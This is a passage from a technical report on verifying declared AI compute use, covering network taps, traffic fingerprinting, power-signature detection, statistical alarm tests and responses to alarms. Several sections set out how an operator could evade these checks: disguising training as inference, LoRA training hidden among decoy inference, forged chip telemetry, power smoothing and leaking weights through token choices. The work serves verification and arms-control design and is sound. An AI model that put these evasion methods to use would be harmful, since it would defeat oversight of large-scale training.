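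The comparison also has to allow for rounding. Adding the same floating-point numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and any change produces a completely different hash. Cankaya therefore suggests either keeping the sampled numbers themselves, so that the verifier can accept a close match, or recording enough about the software to reproduce the calculation exactly. Accepting close matches is easier for operators but makes it possible to hide information in the last digits.

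Several kinds of link are difficult to tap. Splitters work only on optical fiber, and the fastest connections inside a rack often use copper. Cankaya thinks tapping copper would require help from chip or switch manufacturers and at least a year of preparation. The fiber links inside Google's groups of chips have little spare signal strength, so a splitter could interrupt them. A whole training run could take place inside such a group without its traffic crossing a tap on the group's outer links. NVIDIA is also adding encryption to its internal connections, and where the keys never leave the chip, even a willing operator couldn't decrypt a sample.

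Making enough optical switches to sample traffic worldwide would take years. Each unit of 256 GPUs would need its own switch, and Cankaya estimates that the current stock of AI chips is equivalent to about 58,600 such units. The stock projected for 2027 would need about 390,000 switches. Manufacturers made roughly 10,000 in 2023, and he cites a forecast of just over 50,000 a year by 2029.

### Fingerprinting everything at the edge

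Far less data crosses the edge, so a verifier could fingerprint all of it. Cankaya calculates that text traffic for the 256-GPU unit would be 0.77 gigabits per second, which an ordinary network card can handle. Even if traffic were 100 times higher, he estimates that the hardware for a 200,000-GPU data center would cost about 0.01% of what the building costs.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya and four co-authors describe a gateway for checking network traffic against declared work. All traffic in and out of the cluster passes through the gateway, which hashes the content and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The operator stores the original data. Later the verifier picks some hashes, and the operator has to submit the matching requests and answers to a secure facility, which runs the model again and checks that the results give the same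 hashes. The verifier learns whether the check succeeded but never reads the data.

Neither party has to trust the other's processors. A splitter on the verifier's line gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. To stop the operator from smuggling data out, the gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that could carry a message. It uses random numbers that both parties contribute to, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

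Hashes could still reveal text if each covers too little of it. If each message held only one token, a verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matches. The paper recommends at least ten tokens per message or one hash for every hundred messages.

A data center with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, would send out about 40 GB every second. The operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. This is estimated to be less than 1% of the data center's cost, and more compact messages would reduce the storage needed.

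The gateway is better at detecting results that leave the building than at detecting hidden computation. If many samples pass, the verifier can argue that the chips had no time for anything else, but this requires an estimate of how fast the chips could have done the declared work. Making that estimate is another form of the utilisation problem.

An operator could also hide results inside ordinary answers. A language model chooses among several plausible next tokens, and small rounding differences make some of those choices impossible to verify exactly. By one estimate, an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At that rate, a 200,000-GPU cluster running inference at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The example facility could leak 1.6 megabits a second, so sending out the 140 GB model would take about eight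 days, a short wait after a hidden run of 90 days.

Exactly reproducible inference would close most of this gap, and the paper cites evidence that it is already possible when the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. In the research note, Cankaya guesses that strict controls could reduce the hidden channel to around 100 bits a second. At that rate, sending out the same model would take about 350 years. He calls this estimate the most important unknown in judging whether taps at the edge are enough alone.

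So far the gateway exists only as a design. A Python simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 1/8,000 of the speed needed for the 100,000-GPU case, though the paper cites existing devices that process similar traffic at 100 gigabits a second. The design also assumes that guards and inspectors have ruled out every other connection. The gateway doesn't restrict hidden messages coming in, because users' prompts can contain anything.

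### Training that rarely synchronises

All the traffic predictions for training assume that the copies combine their gradients after every step, but they don't have to. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy for H steps before combining its weights with the others, which divides the total traffic by H. A later version sends the weights in fragments at different times, which avoids a large burst. Scher and Thiergart call progress in this kind of training the core problem with exempting small clusters from monitoring, because an operator could combine many of them.

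A team from Google DeepMind and Google Research describes Google's latest version in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). Each group, or learner, runs at its own speed. A central program collects fragments from whichever learners are ready and sends back merged weights, so no learner has to wait for the rest. The team reports results comparable to ordinary training across several model sizes.

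Splitting a training run among independent learners was designed to cope with hardware failures. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, one synchronised system spent 40% of its time on useful work, while 16 independent learners spent 86%. Honest developers may therefore adopt the method for their largest runs. Low traffic between groups of chips would then no longer suggest that they were running inference.

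The physical experiments were much smaller, on the order of a thousand chips. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 290 days to reach 10^25 operations. The failure simulations had at most 16 learners, whereas the example has 125 groups. The reported results don't show that a model would train equally well when split that many ways.

Such training can fit under a bandwidth limit only if developers reduce its traffic enough. With H at 100, each group in the example would send about 2.6 GB a second on average, 21 times the 1-gigabit limit. To stay within the limit, a group would have to train for about 2,100 steps between exchanges. But *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) combines infrequent exchanges with compression and claims up to 3,000 times less communication than ordinary training. With the full reduction, each group would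 send 93 MB per step, or 88 MB a second. Inference messages would add 32 MB a second, bringing the total to 120 MB a second, just under the limit of 125 MB.

The verifier could respond by lowering the limit to 1 MB a second, twice the rate of the bare text. Even the compressed exchange would then take 93 seconds per step, slowing the training by a factor of about 90. But operators would have to strip the messages down to plain text at each group's edge, image generation would become impractical, and loading a 140 GB model would take 39 hours.

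A better response is to combine the bandwidth limit with fingerprinting. A 1-gigabit link is slow enough for the gateway to hash everything that crosses it, so any exchange of weights would have to match declared work. An operator could try to hide the exchange inside ordinary answers, but at 0.1 bits per token a 128-chip group could send only 12,800 bits a second. Sending the 93 MB for a single step would take about 16 hours. The combination therefore works even if the strongest published claim about compression is true, provided that the gateway works as designed and each group is too small to complete a forbidden run alone.

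Training across several buildings would need separate rules, because weights would legitimately move between them. If the verifier monitors all the buildings, it can check that the fingerprints leaving one match those entering another. The verifier could not tell whether chips in a linked building without a gateway were contributing to the same run.

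## Making hidden training look permitted, and what it costs

An operator who trains a model while declaring inference has to make the readings on every instrument the verifier has installed look like inference. Total energy has to match the prediction, and the power record can't show the rhythm of training. If there is a probe on a chip's supply cable, the fine detail of the current has to resemble inference too. Traffic between groups of chips has to stay low. Heat is the easiest to match, because it will look right if the metered energy does and nothing bypasses the meter.

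Researchers have tested or described six kinds of disguise:

| Kind of disguise | Target | What it leaves unchanged | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the timing of training steps | Rhythm | Gradient traffic | Idle chips, or less learning per operation |
| Mixing in permitted work | Rhythm and fine detail | The energy that training needs | Chip time |
| Shrinking the weight update | Fine detail | The rest of each training step | Fewer weights can change |
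| Smoothing power with storage | Rhythm at the site meter | Power on the chips' side of the storage | Equipment |
| Degrading the measurement | Rhythm | Readings from other instruments | Depends on the method |
| Forging telemetry | The chip's own readings | Everything measured from outside | No lost computing |

An operator could also keep the energy use of hidden work within the uncertainty of the energy budget, or corrupt the reference recordings, but neither changes how the training looks in the measurements.

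### Lost throughput and lost learning

A disguise can slow training in two ways. It can reduce throughput, because chips that sit idle or run decoy inference process less training data per hour. It can also keep the chips busy with real training but make each operation improve the model less. This second loss doesn't show up in the number of tokens processed per second, so the operator notices it only when the model needs more data to reach the same quality.

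The difference matters for rules that count operations, because making up for lost learning takes extra training operations, while idle time adds none. Suppose a model normally takes 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If a disguise nearly doubles the training it needs, the run crosses the threshold and uses nearly twice the energy.

### Eight disguises against the facility meter

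In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham assumed that the operator knows how the tracker works and which threshold and meter it uses. They simulated eight ways to change the power pattern of the main training run, at a total of 46 settings. At 43 of them, the tracker still detected at least 95% of five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Tests that look for a fixed frequency did far worse. Seven of the eight disguises hid a large share of windows from them, and one hid 88% without slowing training. Hiding training therefore slows it substantially only when the test follows the line as it moves.

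Adding idle time of random length between steps hid at most 24% of windows from the tracker. On a single A100, it also made training take 159% longer, a 61% loss of throughput. The researchers measured the overhead of only four of the eight disguises.

The tracker caught every window in which training was mixed with other work, but this is weak evidence because the other work in this test was smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, whose own rhythms the tracker may have detected. In the simulation of innocent loads, the three decision rules caught every run that shared the meter equally with unrelated work, but none of them relied on the tracker alone.

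Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid most windows. One form of it hid 55% and another hid 73%, and neither reduced throughput. A better test, which considers all possible paths through the spectrogram instead of only the best one, raised detection from 45% to 61% for the first form and from 28% to 36% for the second. That still left about 39% of windows hidden with the first form and 64% with the second.

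This disguise costs learning, because it makes some batches very large. A standard model of training says that a step on a batch of size B makes this fraction of the progress of an ideal step:

progress = B ÷ (B + B_c)

where B_c is the critical batch size. A batch of size B_c makes 50% of the ideal progress, and one nine times as large makes 90%. The larger batch takes nine times the computation for 1.8 times the progress, so each operation achieves only a fifth as much.

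To measure how much extra data disguised training needs, the researchers trained a 30-million-parameter language model on 400 million tokens, three times for each schedule. They then calculated how many tokens ordinary training needed to reach the same final loss (the model's prediction error). The form that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more data than ordinary training, and the form that hid 73% needed 93% more. Tuning the training settings separately for the disguised and ordinary runs reduced the 93% to 81%. The researchers didn't retune the form that hid 55%.

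These overheads may not hold for large models. Llama 3 405B is about 13,500 times the size of the test model, and the overhead depends on how the batches compare with the critical batch size. For the first form, the formula's predicted overhead falls from 184% to 53% as the critical batch size grows sixteenfold. The formula also predicted 163% for the small model, well below the measured 267%, so its predictions are unreliable and could be too high or too low.

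### Catching a disguised run over a day

A training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so a disguise that hides 73% of windows can still fail. The researchers combined the evidence from successive windows. They compared each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated honest windows and calculated

e = 1 ÷ (2 × √p)

where p is roughly the share of honest windows that scored at least as high. The verifier multiplies the e values together and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A typical honest window has a p of 0.5 and an e of 0.71, which lowers the product. A window in the top 1% has an e of 5, and five of those in a row (25 minutes) bring the product from 1 to 3,125. If honest windows are independent of each other, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% per run however long the verifier watches.

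| Form of varied work per step | Windows hidden | Runs caught in 1 hour | In 6 hours | In 24 hours | Extra training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55% | 68% | 100% | 100% | 267% |
| Second | 73% | 44% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

The test raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, which is consistent with the intended rate. At a real site, a background job lasting weeks could make honest windows resemble each other, which would make false alarms more common.

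Waiting longer would catch few of the remaining 13%. For 25 of the 200 runs in the second group, the product did not tend to grow, so this test would probably never flag them. The 87% detection rate is also an average over runs whose cadences the researchers drew at random. The disguise works only at some cadences, and an operator who knows the detector could choose one of those, so the rate against such an operator could be much lower.

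### Disguises against the supply-cable probe

Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises on the H200, making 680 recordings with the same 17 language models they had used for ordinary work. For each disguise, they evaluated one classifier trained without any disguises and another trained on the other three.

| Disguise | Throughput lost | Detected without disguised examples | Detected after learning the other three |
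|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the weight update | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing training with decoy inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA training with decoy inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |

The overhead figures come from four of the models, and the detection ranges reflect differences among all 17. Splitting up the update reduced the operator's throughput by up to 56% without hiding anything.

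LoRA training was harder to detect because its weight update is brief. The classifier calculates its features over a whole five-second recording, so a short update in the middle of inference barely changes them. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that checks for the update itself, which appears as a short, deep dip in the current with the right mix of frequencies. With this rule, the classifier trained on the other disguises detected 98–100% of the LoRA recordings.

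They designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so it may not work as well against new disguises. They also set its threshold so that it added no false alarms on their ordinary recordings, which means that result doesn't show how the rule would perform on new recordings.

The throughput figures don't account for any reduction in how much the model learns. LoRA restricts which weights can change, so it is better suited to adapting a finished model than to training a new one. Using LoRA covertly may still matter to a verifier if an agreement restricts fine-tuning.

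### Disguises against chip telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises and then refitted the classifier with examples of them. To measure how well it detected unfamiliar disguises, they fitted the classifier without one family at a time and tested it on that family. It detected 92% on average and at least 90% for 15 of the 20 families.

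In the last round, the evader could inspect the classifier, and some of the resulting disguises escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After refitting, the classifier caught all the disguises it had learned from. When the researchers left one family of disguises out of the refitting data, the classifier detected only 43% of LoRA training mixed with other work, compared with 87% for full-model training.

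The four disguises that spread training over several GPUs were much easier to detect, with detection rates of at least 99.6%, partly because traffic between the GPUs provided extra clues. This result is encouraging because large models need many GPUs, but the tests used at most eight.

Rahman and Tajdari call the economics of dilution and idle time "unviable at frontier scale". The claim needs more evidence, because they leave to future work how much performance is lost to disguises made with inside knowledge. Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements suggest that a run disguised this way might take up to about three times as long, which would be expensive but possible.

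Some disguises also left traces that didn't appear in the GPU's telemetry. On the desktop computer with the smart plug, four kinds of disguise made the processor work so hard that the machine, excluding its GPU, drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary work. A data-center server has more GPUs for each processor, so the extra power would probably be a smaller share of its total.

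### Forged telemetry

If the operator can forge the telemetry, none of these detection rates apply. Forging doesn't reduce training throughput or how much the model learns. Until chips can protect and sign their activity readings, the verifier's main defense is to compare those readings with measurements from an outside meter.

An old recording of inference would probably differ from the meter's readings at some point. An operator could avoid this by measuring the site's real power and adjusting the forged readings to match. But if the meter is fast enough to record the rhythm of training, the forged readings would have to contain that rhythm too. The forgery therefore works best where the outside meter is slow or another disguise has already removed the rhythm.

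### Power smoothing for the grid's sake

Batteries or capacitors between the chips and the meter could remove the rhythm without slowing training. They supply extra power while the chips compute and recharge while the chips communicate, so the load at the meter stays steady. Kimpson, Baker and Graham acknowledge that a large enough store would erase the signature from their meter's readings, and they didn't model one.

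Honest operators have good reasons to install such equipment. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, describe a 40-megawatt cluster whose power fell at up to 194 megawatts a second after a fault, while a 200-megawatt gas turbine used for balancing may adjust by only 0.5 megawatts a second. They also report that some areas may turn down new data centers that don't accept strict limits on how fast their power changes. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) mentions proposed connection requirements that would limit the size of oscillations at each frequency. According to Mughees and colleagues, the North American grid-reliability body NERC named AI training in May 2026, alongside electric arc furnaces, as the kind of load most likely to cause forced oscillations.

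The equipment is fairly cheap. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that smooths 10 kilowatts of rack power with $3,500 of parts and works with any training software. The example facility's servers draw 15.8 megawatts, so they would need about 1,580 units, costing $5.5 million. Going by Cankaya's cost estimate for network taps, 16,000 GPUs with their supporting equipment cost about $780 million, so smoothing would add less than 1%. The operator would also lose some energy in each cycle and have to replace worn storage. At one cycle a second, 90 days of training would charge and discharge the storage 7.8 million times.

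Storage built to satisfy a grid operator may not hide training. In one example, Jensen and colleagues limit the 40-megawatt cluster's power changes to 2 megawatts a second. Scaled to the 20-megawatt facility, that limit is 1 megawatt a second. A 1 Hz swing has only half a second to rise or fall, so a 3.6-megawatt swing would shrink to 0.5 megawatts or less. The tracker compares each frequency with its neighbors, so it might still find the line if smoothing weakened the line and the neighboring frequencies by a similar amount.

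Other designs smooth power draw more strongly. The rack power supply in *EasyRider* spreads an 80% drop in power over thirty seconds or more, which would greatly weaken a one-second rhythm.

Smoothing slower power swings takes more storage. Mughees and colleagues estimate how long a store can cover a change in power by dividing its energy by the size of the change. Covering 3.6 megawatts for half a second takes 0.5 kilowatt-hours. *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) reports a training cycle of about 20 seconds, and covering the same change for half that cycle would take about 10 kilowatt-hours. Either amount is small for a large data center, but existing backup batteries may not be suitable. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) notes that they weren't designed for sustained, repeated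 smoothing, and describes controlling larger batteries for this purpose as an open challenge.

### Moving the meter behind the storage

The verifier can put a meter between the storage and the chips, where the power still swings, or on the storage itself. To flatten the load, the storage has to charge and discharge in step with training, so its current rises and falls with the training too.

| Where the smoothing happens | Where a meter can find the rhythm | Inside the rack? |
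|---|---|---|
| Battery at the grid connection | On the battery's cable, or between it and the halls | No |
| Storage for a row of racks | On the storage, or on the cables to the racks | No |
| Batteries or capacitors in a rack | On the storage, or between it and the servers | Yes |
| Capacitors in a server | Close to the chips | Yes |
| Software or power controls on the chips | Nowhere, if the smoothing is complete | Not applicable |

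The verifier can handle the first two cases with only a few more meters outside the racks. Energy storage inside racks is harder, and NVIDIA already sells it. Mughees and colleagues cite NVIDIA's claim that storage shelves in its GB300 NVL72 racks reduce peak power drawn from the grid by about 30%. At 72 GPUs per rack, a site with 16,000 GPUs would have about 222 racks, and the verifier would need a meter inside each one. Inspectors would have to install and protect those meters among the operator's equipment, which removes much of the appeal of measuring from outside.

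*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) describes capacitors even closer to the chips, which absorb power changes lasting microseconds to milliseconds. They can't store enough energy to replace rack batteries, so they are less useful for hiding a one-second rhythm. They might blur some of the fine detail that a supply-cable probe relies on, depending on where the probe is placed.

When the chips themselves smooth their power draw, the rhythm doesn't appear anywhere on the power cables. Meta's dip-filling software works this way, and Ardestani and colleagues report that an engineer can turn it on with a single setting. Mughees and colleagues also mention GPU controls that keep power above a minimum level. The simulated tracker still caught every run when the operator filled the dips, but power in that simulation continued to vary from step to step, whereas Meta's software removed the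 pulses on a real cluster.

If communication takes up 30% of each cycle, filling a 3.6-megawatt dip raises the site's average power draw by 1.1 megawatts. This is about half the example facility's 2-megawatt detection limit, so the energy comparison probably wouldn't reveal it. A probe on the supply cable might distinguish the filler from real training, but filling the dips wasn't one of Gargiulo and Kulp's four disguises.

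A very steady load could look suspicious, because inference normally fluctuates. But an honest operator with smoothing equipment would show the same steady load and could cite the grid's rules as the reason.

### Would the cost deter a state?

The example facility's 16,000 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second at 40% utilisation. If the costs measured on single chips and small models applied there, training would take this long:

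| Disguise | Extra time | Run of 10^25 operations | Run of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 18 days | 181 days |
| Smoothing with storage | None | 18 days | 181 days |
| Varied work per step (second form) | 93% | 35 days | 349 days |
| Mixing with decoy inference | Up to 128% | 41 days | 413 days |
| Idle time of random length | 159% | 47 days | 468 days |

The operation counts are those an undisguised run would need. A company that varied the work per step would use almost twice as much computing as a competitor to train the same model. It would also finish the larger run more than five months after the competitor, which might have released something better by then. That could easily outweigh the benefit of breaking the rules.

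A state might care much less about the money. If it wanted a model for military use, 17 extra days on the smaller run would be a minor delay, and it could shorten the larger run by using more chips. The measured slowdowns are well above the 20% that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could accept, but there is no evidence of how much more a determined government would tolerate.

The risk of getting caught may matter more to a state than the cost of computing, especially if detection would lead its rivals to abandon an agreement. A longer run usually gives the verifier more chances to detect it. The extra time wouldn't help with the few simulated runs that the combined test would never flag, or where the verifier can't measure power use before it is smoothed. A state that builds its own data centers could plan for such smoothing from the start and justify it as a way to protect the grid.

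## Reading several discrepancies together and acting on an alarm

A cheat that one instrument misses may show up on another. For example, a battery that smooths the power at the meter doesn't change the traffic between groups of chips, and a slow network doesn't hide the heat of an undeclared server. Comparing instruments also helps honest operators, because a faulty meter distorts only its own readings.

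### What each cause would do to the readings

In the table, "high" and "low" mean higher or lower than the declaration predicts. The last column is for chips that sign a log of their activity, which no chip does yet.

| Cause | Power | Traffic between groups | Heat | Attested activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared chips on a metered cable | High | As declared, unless they use tapped links | Matches the meter | As declared |
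| Undeclared chips on a hidden cable | As declared | As declared, unless they use tapped links | Above metered power | As declared |
| Hidden job on declared chips | High, or within the energy uncertainty | High if the job spans groups | Matches the meter | More than declared |
| Training declared as inference | Total can match, but may have a training rhythm | High if groups synchronise often | Matches the meter | Training |
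| False or old chip reports | May not fit the reports | May not fit the reports | Matches the meter | As declared |
| Meter that reads too high | High by a fixed percentage | As declared | Below metered power | As declared |
| Failed pump or fan | Low, as hot chips slow down | Low | Below metered power while equipment warms up | Slower clocks, late work |
| Undeclared maintenance | Low while servers are off, high during tests | Low, with bursts during network tests | Matches the meter | Missing replies, restarts |

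These patterns follow from how each instrument works, but nobody appears to have published a test that combines all four kinds of evidence at one site. Kimpson and colleagues studied only power and left other channels to future work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* covers only current and lists communication between chips among the signals it leaves out. The experiments that combined power with traffic took both from the chips' own telemetry, and none measured the heat leaving a building. For now, the verifier can use a pattern in the table to decide what to check next, but not as proof of what happened.

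### High power, with everything else as declared

Suppose the meter at the 20-megawatt example facility averages 22.5 megawatts for a day. All 16,000 chips return valid signatures, their logs match the declared training run, and network traffic is normal. If the logs are genuine, no hidden job is running on the declared chips. The remaining explanations are undeclared chips, a faulty meter, or a wrong power prediction.

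The verifier can check the heat next. An extra 2.5 megawatts would supply about 2,000 undeclared GPUs, which would add roughly 2.2 megawatts of heat to the cooling water, and the rest of the power would run extra cooling. The heat measurement has an error of about 0.3 megawatts, so the increase should be easy to see. If the heat hasn't risen, the extra power reading probably comes from the meter or the cooling plant, though undeclared servers that used only air cooling would produce the same pattern.

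If the heat has risen, the declared job may be using more energy than predicted. That would raise the readings on every panel that feeds the job, while undeclared chips would raise them only on the panels that supply those chips. But an operator who spread 2,000 undeclared chips over 100 panels would add about 20 kilowatts to each, and the readings would look as if the job's energy use had been underestimated.

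A short pause in the declared work could help identify the cause of the discrepancy. With every declared chip idle, the predicted reading falls to about 5.4 megawatts. If the verifier had underestimated the job's energy, the discrepancy should disappear. If the meter reads 12.5% too high, the discrepancy should shrink to about 0.7 megawatts. If undeclared chips keep running, it should stay at 2.5 megawatts, which would be strong evidence of undeclared equipment. A discrepancy that disappears proves little, because the operator carries out the pause and could stop undeclared chips too.

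### Normal power, with too much traffic

Suppose the operator declares only inference, with each copy of the model running within a single group of 128 chips. Measured power matches the prediction, but the network taps record far more data moving between groups than prompts and answers require.

Scher and Thiergart estimated training and inference traffic for Llama 3 405B. In ordinary training, a group of 128 H100s would send 131 gigabytes a second and receive the same amount. In inference, the group would receive about 85 kilobytes of text a second. Even 1% of the training traffic would be about 15,000 times the inference traffic.

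Training can draw as much power as the inference it replaces, so the normal power reading shouldn't reassure the verifier. Averaging the two results into a single score would let the normal power reading offset the suspicious result.

The traffic may have an innocent explanation, such as loading a new model or splitting inference between groups. Its timing and direction help distinguish these from training. Scher and Thiergart's proposed bandwidth limit would also make model loading easier to recognise. At their suggested limit of 1 megabit per second per group, loading Llama 3 405B would take about 75 days, so they would allow occasional fast transfers, for example once every 48 hours. A large transfer at any other time would need an explanation.

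If the traffic and the power draw repeat at the same interval, the chips are probably working in step. That suggests training, though another synchronised program could produce the same pattern. The verifier could find out which it is by examining the data. If the gateway from *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* were at the edge of each group, the verifier could choose hashes from the suspicious minutes instead of a random sample. The operator couldn't substitute harmless data, because its hashes wouldn't match the gateway's.

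### Matching clocks and boundaries

Records that cover different minutes or different equipment create false discrepancies. Suppose the declared job adds 12.1 megawatts when it starts, and the meter's clock is one minute off from the job log. Average power over the five minutes around the start will differ from the prediction by 2.4 megawatts, above the facility's detection limit of 2 megawatts. Averaged over a day, the same clock error produces a difference of 8 kilowatts. The error can also be recognised because the discrepancy has one sign when the job starts and the opposite sign when it stops.

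Comparing individual training steps requires much better timing. If a step takes one second, an error of half a second can make bursts of gradient traffic appear to coincide with high power instead of with the dips in power. The clocks would have to agree to within perhaps a tenth of a second. The verifier can run its own meters and taps from one clock, but the operator may be able to influence the time in a chip's report. A nonce limits this problem, because the chip must have signed its reply after the verifier sent the nonce and before the reply arrived.

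Heat measurements lag behind power measurements. If the pipes between the servers and the sensor hold 50 cubic meters of water and the flow is 239 kilograms a second, a change in heat takes about three and a half minutes to reach the sensor, in addition to the time the equipment takes to warm up. The verifier should therefore compare heat with power over periods of hours.

The readings being compared also have to cover the same equipment. A panel might feed 25 servers, while a tapped group contains 16 and a cooling loop serves a whole hall. If a technician moves eight busy servers to another panel, the first panel will read 63 kilowatts lower than expected and the second 63 kilowatts higher, although the site's total power and heat stay the same. The verifier therefore needs a dated record of which chips belong to each panel, loop and tap.

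Smaller measurement boundaries make the prediction easier but need more instruments. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who measures only the chips' power needs to know only the chips' efficiency. If the boundary also includes processors, network switches and cooling, the verifier has to estimate and subtract the energy each uses. They suggest that a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data center, whereas precise readings for each chip might require changes to server design.

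### Adding up evidence over a day

A disguise may hide most five-minute windows of training but not all, so the verifier has to decide how many suspicious windows are enough to act on. One is too few because, at the 1% threshold, an honest site would have at least one false alarm on 94% of days if its windows are independent.

The day-long test in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* works like a series of bets against the operator's honesty. The verifier starts with one imaginary unit of money and bets everything it has on each window. Each window has a p value, which is low when few honest windows score as high. The verifier's money is multiplied by the window's e value, 1 ÷ (2 × √p), and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 1,000 units.

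For an honest site, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of e over that range is

∫₀¹ 1 ÷ (2√p) dp = 1,

so the bets are fair, and the expected amount of money stays at 1 after any number of windows. Now suppose that more than one honest site in 1,000 eventually reached 1,000 units. A gambler who always stopped at that moment would finish with more than 1 unit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays below 0.1%, whether the verifier stops after an hour or a month. This result is called Ville's inequality.

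No single window can trigger the alarm. With 5,000 reference windows, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 5,001, which gives an e-value of about 35. Reaching the alarm threshold of 1,000 takes at least two such windows, or ten minutes.

Against the disguise that hid 73% of windows, the test detected 87% of runs within a day, but this rate depended strongly on the run's cadence. For runs between about 0.9 and 1.3 Hz, the tracker detected only 1–7% of windows, compared with the 1% that an honest site produces by chance. Kimpson, Baker and Graham also tried counting the detected windows. That rule also kept to its false-alarm rate, but it caught fewer runs and required the verifier to choose the length of observation in advance.

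In the simulation, each training run began at the same time as the test. At a real site, training might begin after weeks of permitted work. A typical honest window multiplies the test's money by about 0.82, which leaves around 10^−24 units after a day. Later evidence of training would take far too long to make up that loss. The verifier could start a new test every day, but each test would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, so an honest site would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm over a year.

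### When errors repeat

The 0.1% limit holds only if honest windows are independent, and they may not be when a permitted job runs for weeks. If the job's power pattern kept every window in the top 5% of the reference scores, each window would multiply the money by 2.24, and the alarm would go off after nine windows, or 45 minutes. Any steady condition that keeps p below a quarter also keeps e above 1, so it will eventually trigger the alarm.

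In the worst case, each honest site would get the same score in every window, and about 24% of honest sites would set off the alarm within a day, instead of 0.1%. Kimpson, Baker and Graham recommend calibrating the test on each facility's own windows. Those windows would need to cover the permitted jobs that last for weeks.

The same problem arises when a verifier combines instruments. Suppose separate tests of power and traffic each have a 5% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, only 0.25% of honest sites will set off both. But the verifier predicts power and traffic from the same declaration, so an honest operator who forgets to declare a job may set off both tests.

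When tests produce e values, averaging them is safer than multiplying them. Multiplying requires independence, whereas the average has an expected value of at most 1 for an honest site even when the errors are correlated. If the power test gives 40 and the traffic test gives 60, the product is 2,400 and the average is 50. A verifier who uses the average will need more evidence before raising an alarm, but a shared error won't invalidate the calculation.

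### How many alarms a site would produce

The signature check on one H200 raised one false alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time. If a verifier put a probe on each of the example facility's 16,000 GPUs and all of them had the same false alarm rate, there would be about 1,900 false alarms an hour. This estimate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* gives a 95% upper limit of 0.6 false alarms an hour per GPU, which would be 9,600 an hour across the site. For text generation, the upper limit is based on only 28 minutes of recording and would be about 100,000 an hour across the site.

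To limit the site to one false alarm a day, each GPU could cause one only about every 44 years. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours without an alarm, or three days of the whole facility running permitted work.

The verifier could instead respond only when many GPUs are in alarm at once. In the idle recordings, the signature check was in alarm at most about 0.1% of the time. At that rate, an average of 16 GPUs across the facility would be in alarm at any moment. If the false alarms were independent, a hidden job that used a full group of 128 GPUs would stand out clearly. But a routine software update that changed how the declared model used the chips could put thousands of GPUs into alarm together.

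A verifier could also use fewer probes. If hidden work occupies 10% of the GPUs, 29 randomly placed probes have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it occupies only one group of 128 GPUs, the verifier needs about 370 probes for the same chance. The operator must not know which GPUs the verifier is watching, because it could easily move the hidden work to others. The verifier might have to fit probes everywhere and secretly choose which ones to record.

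| Arrangement | False alarms a day at an honest site | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One site meter, each five-minute window judged alone | About 3 | Simulation |
| One site meter, day-long test | About 0.001 | Simulation |
| 29 sampled probes | About 83 | One alarm on one idle GPU |
| 16,000 probes | About 46,000 | One alarm on one idle GPU |

Meters on the feeds look like the better choice for continuous monitoring because they produce far fewer alarms and can reveal undeclared chips, which would have no probes. Their main weakness is that they give little detail about which job is running. Probes would be more useful on the chips behind a suspicious panel, where the verifier would deal with about 200 GPUs instead of 16,000.

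### After an alarm

Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration.

The easiest step is to check the instruments. The verifier can look for signs of tampering, compare the meter with a calibrated one and confirm that the clocks and equipment map are correct. Baker and colleagues suggest following the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors read the devices' logs on site while the facility's owner watches. The owner could also examine a random sample of the devices to make sure they don't collect anything they shouldn't.

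If the discrepancy remains, the verifier asks the operator to explain it. Arms-control treaties have used permanent expert commissions to handle such questions, so that not every one becomes a diplomatic dispute. Some explanations are easy to confirm. For example, a repair should appear in both the maintenance records and the restart times of the affected chips.

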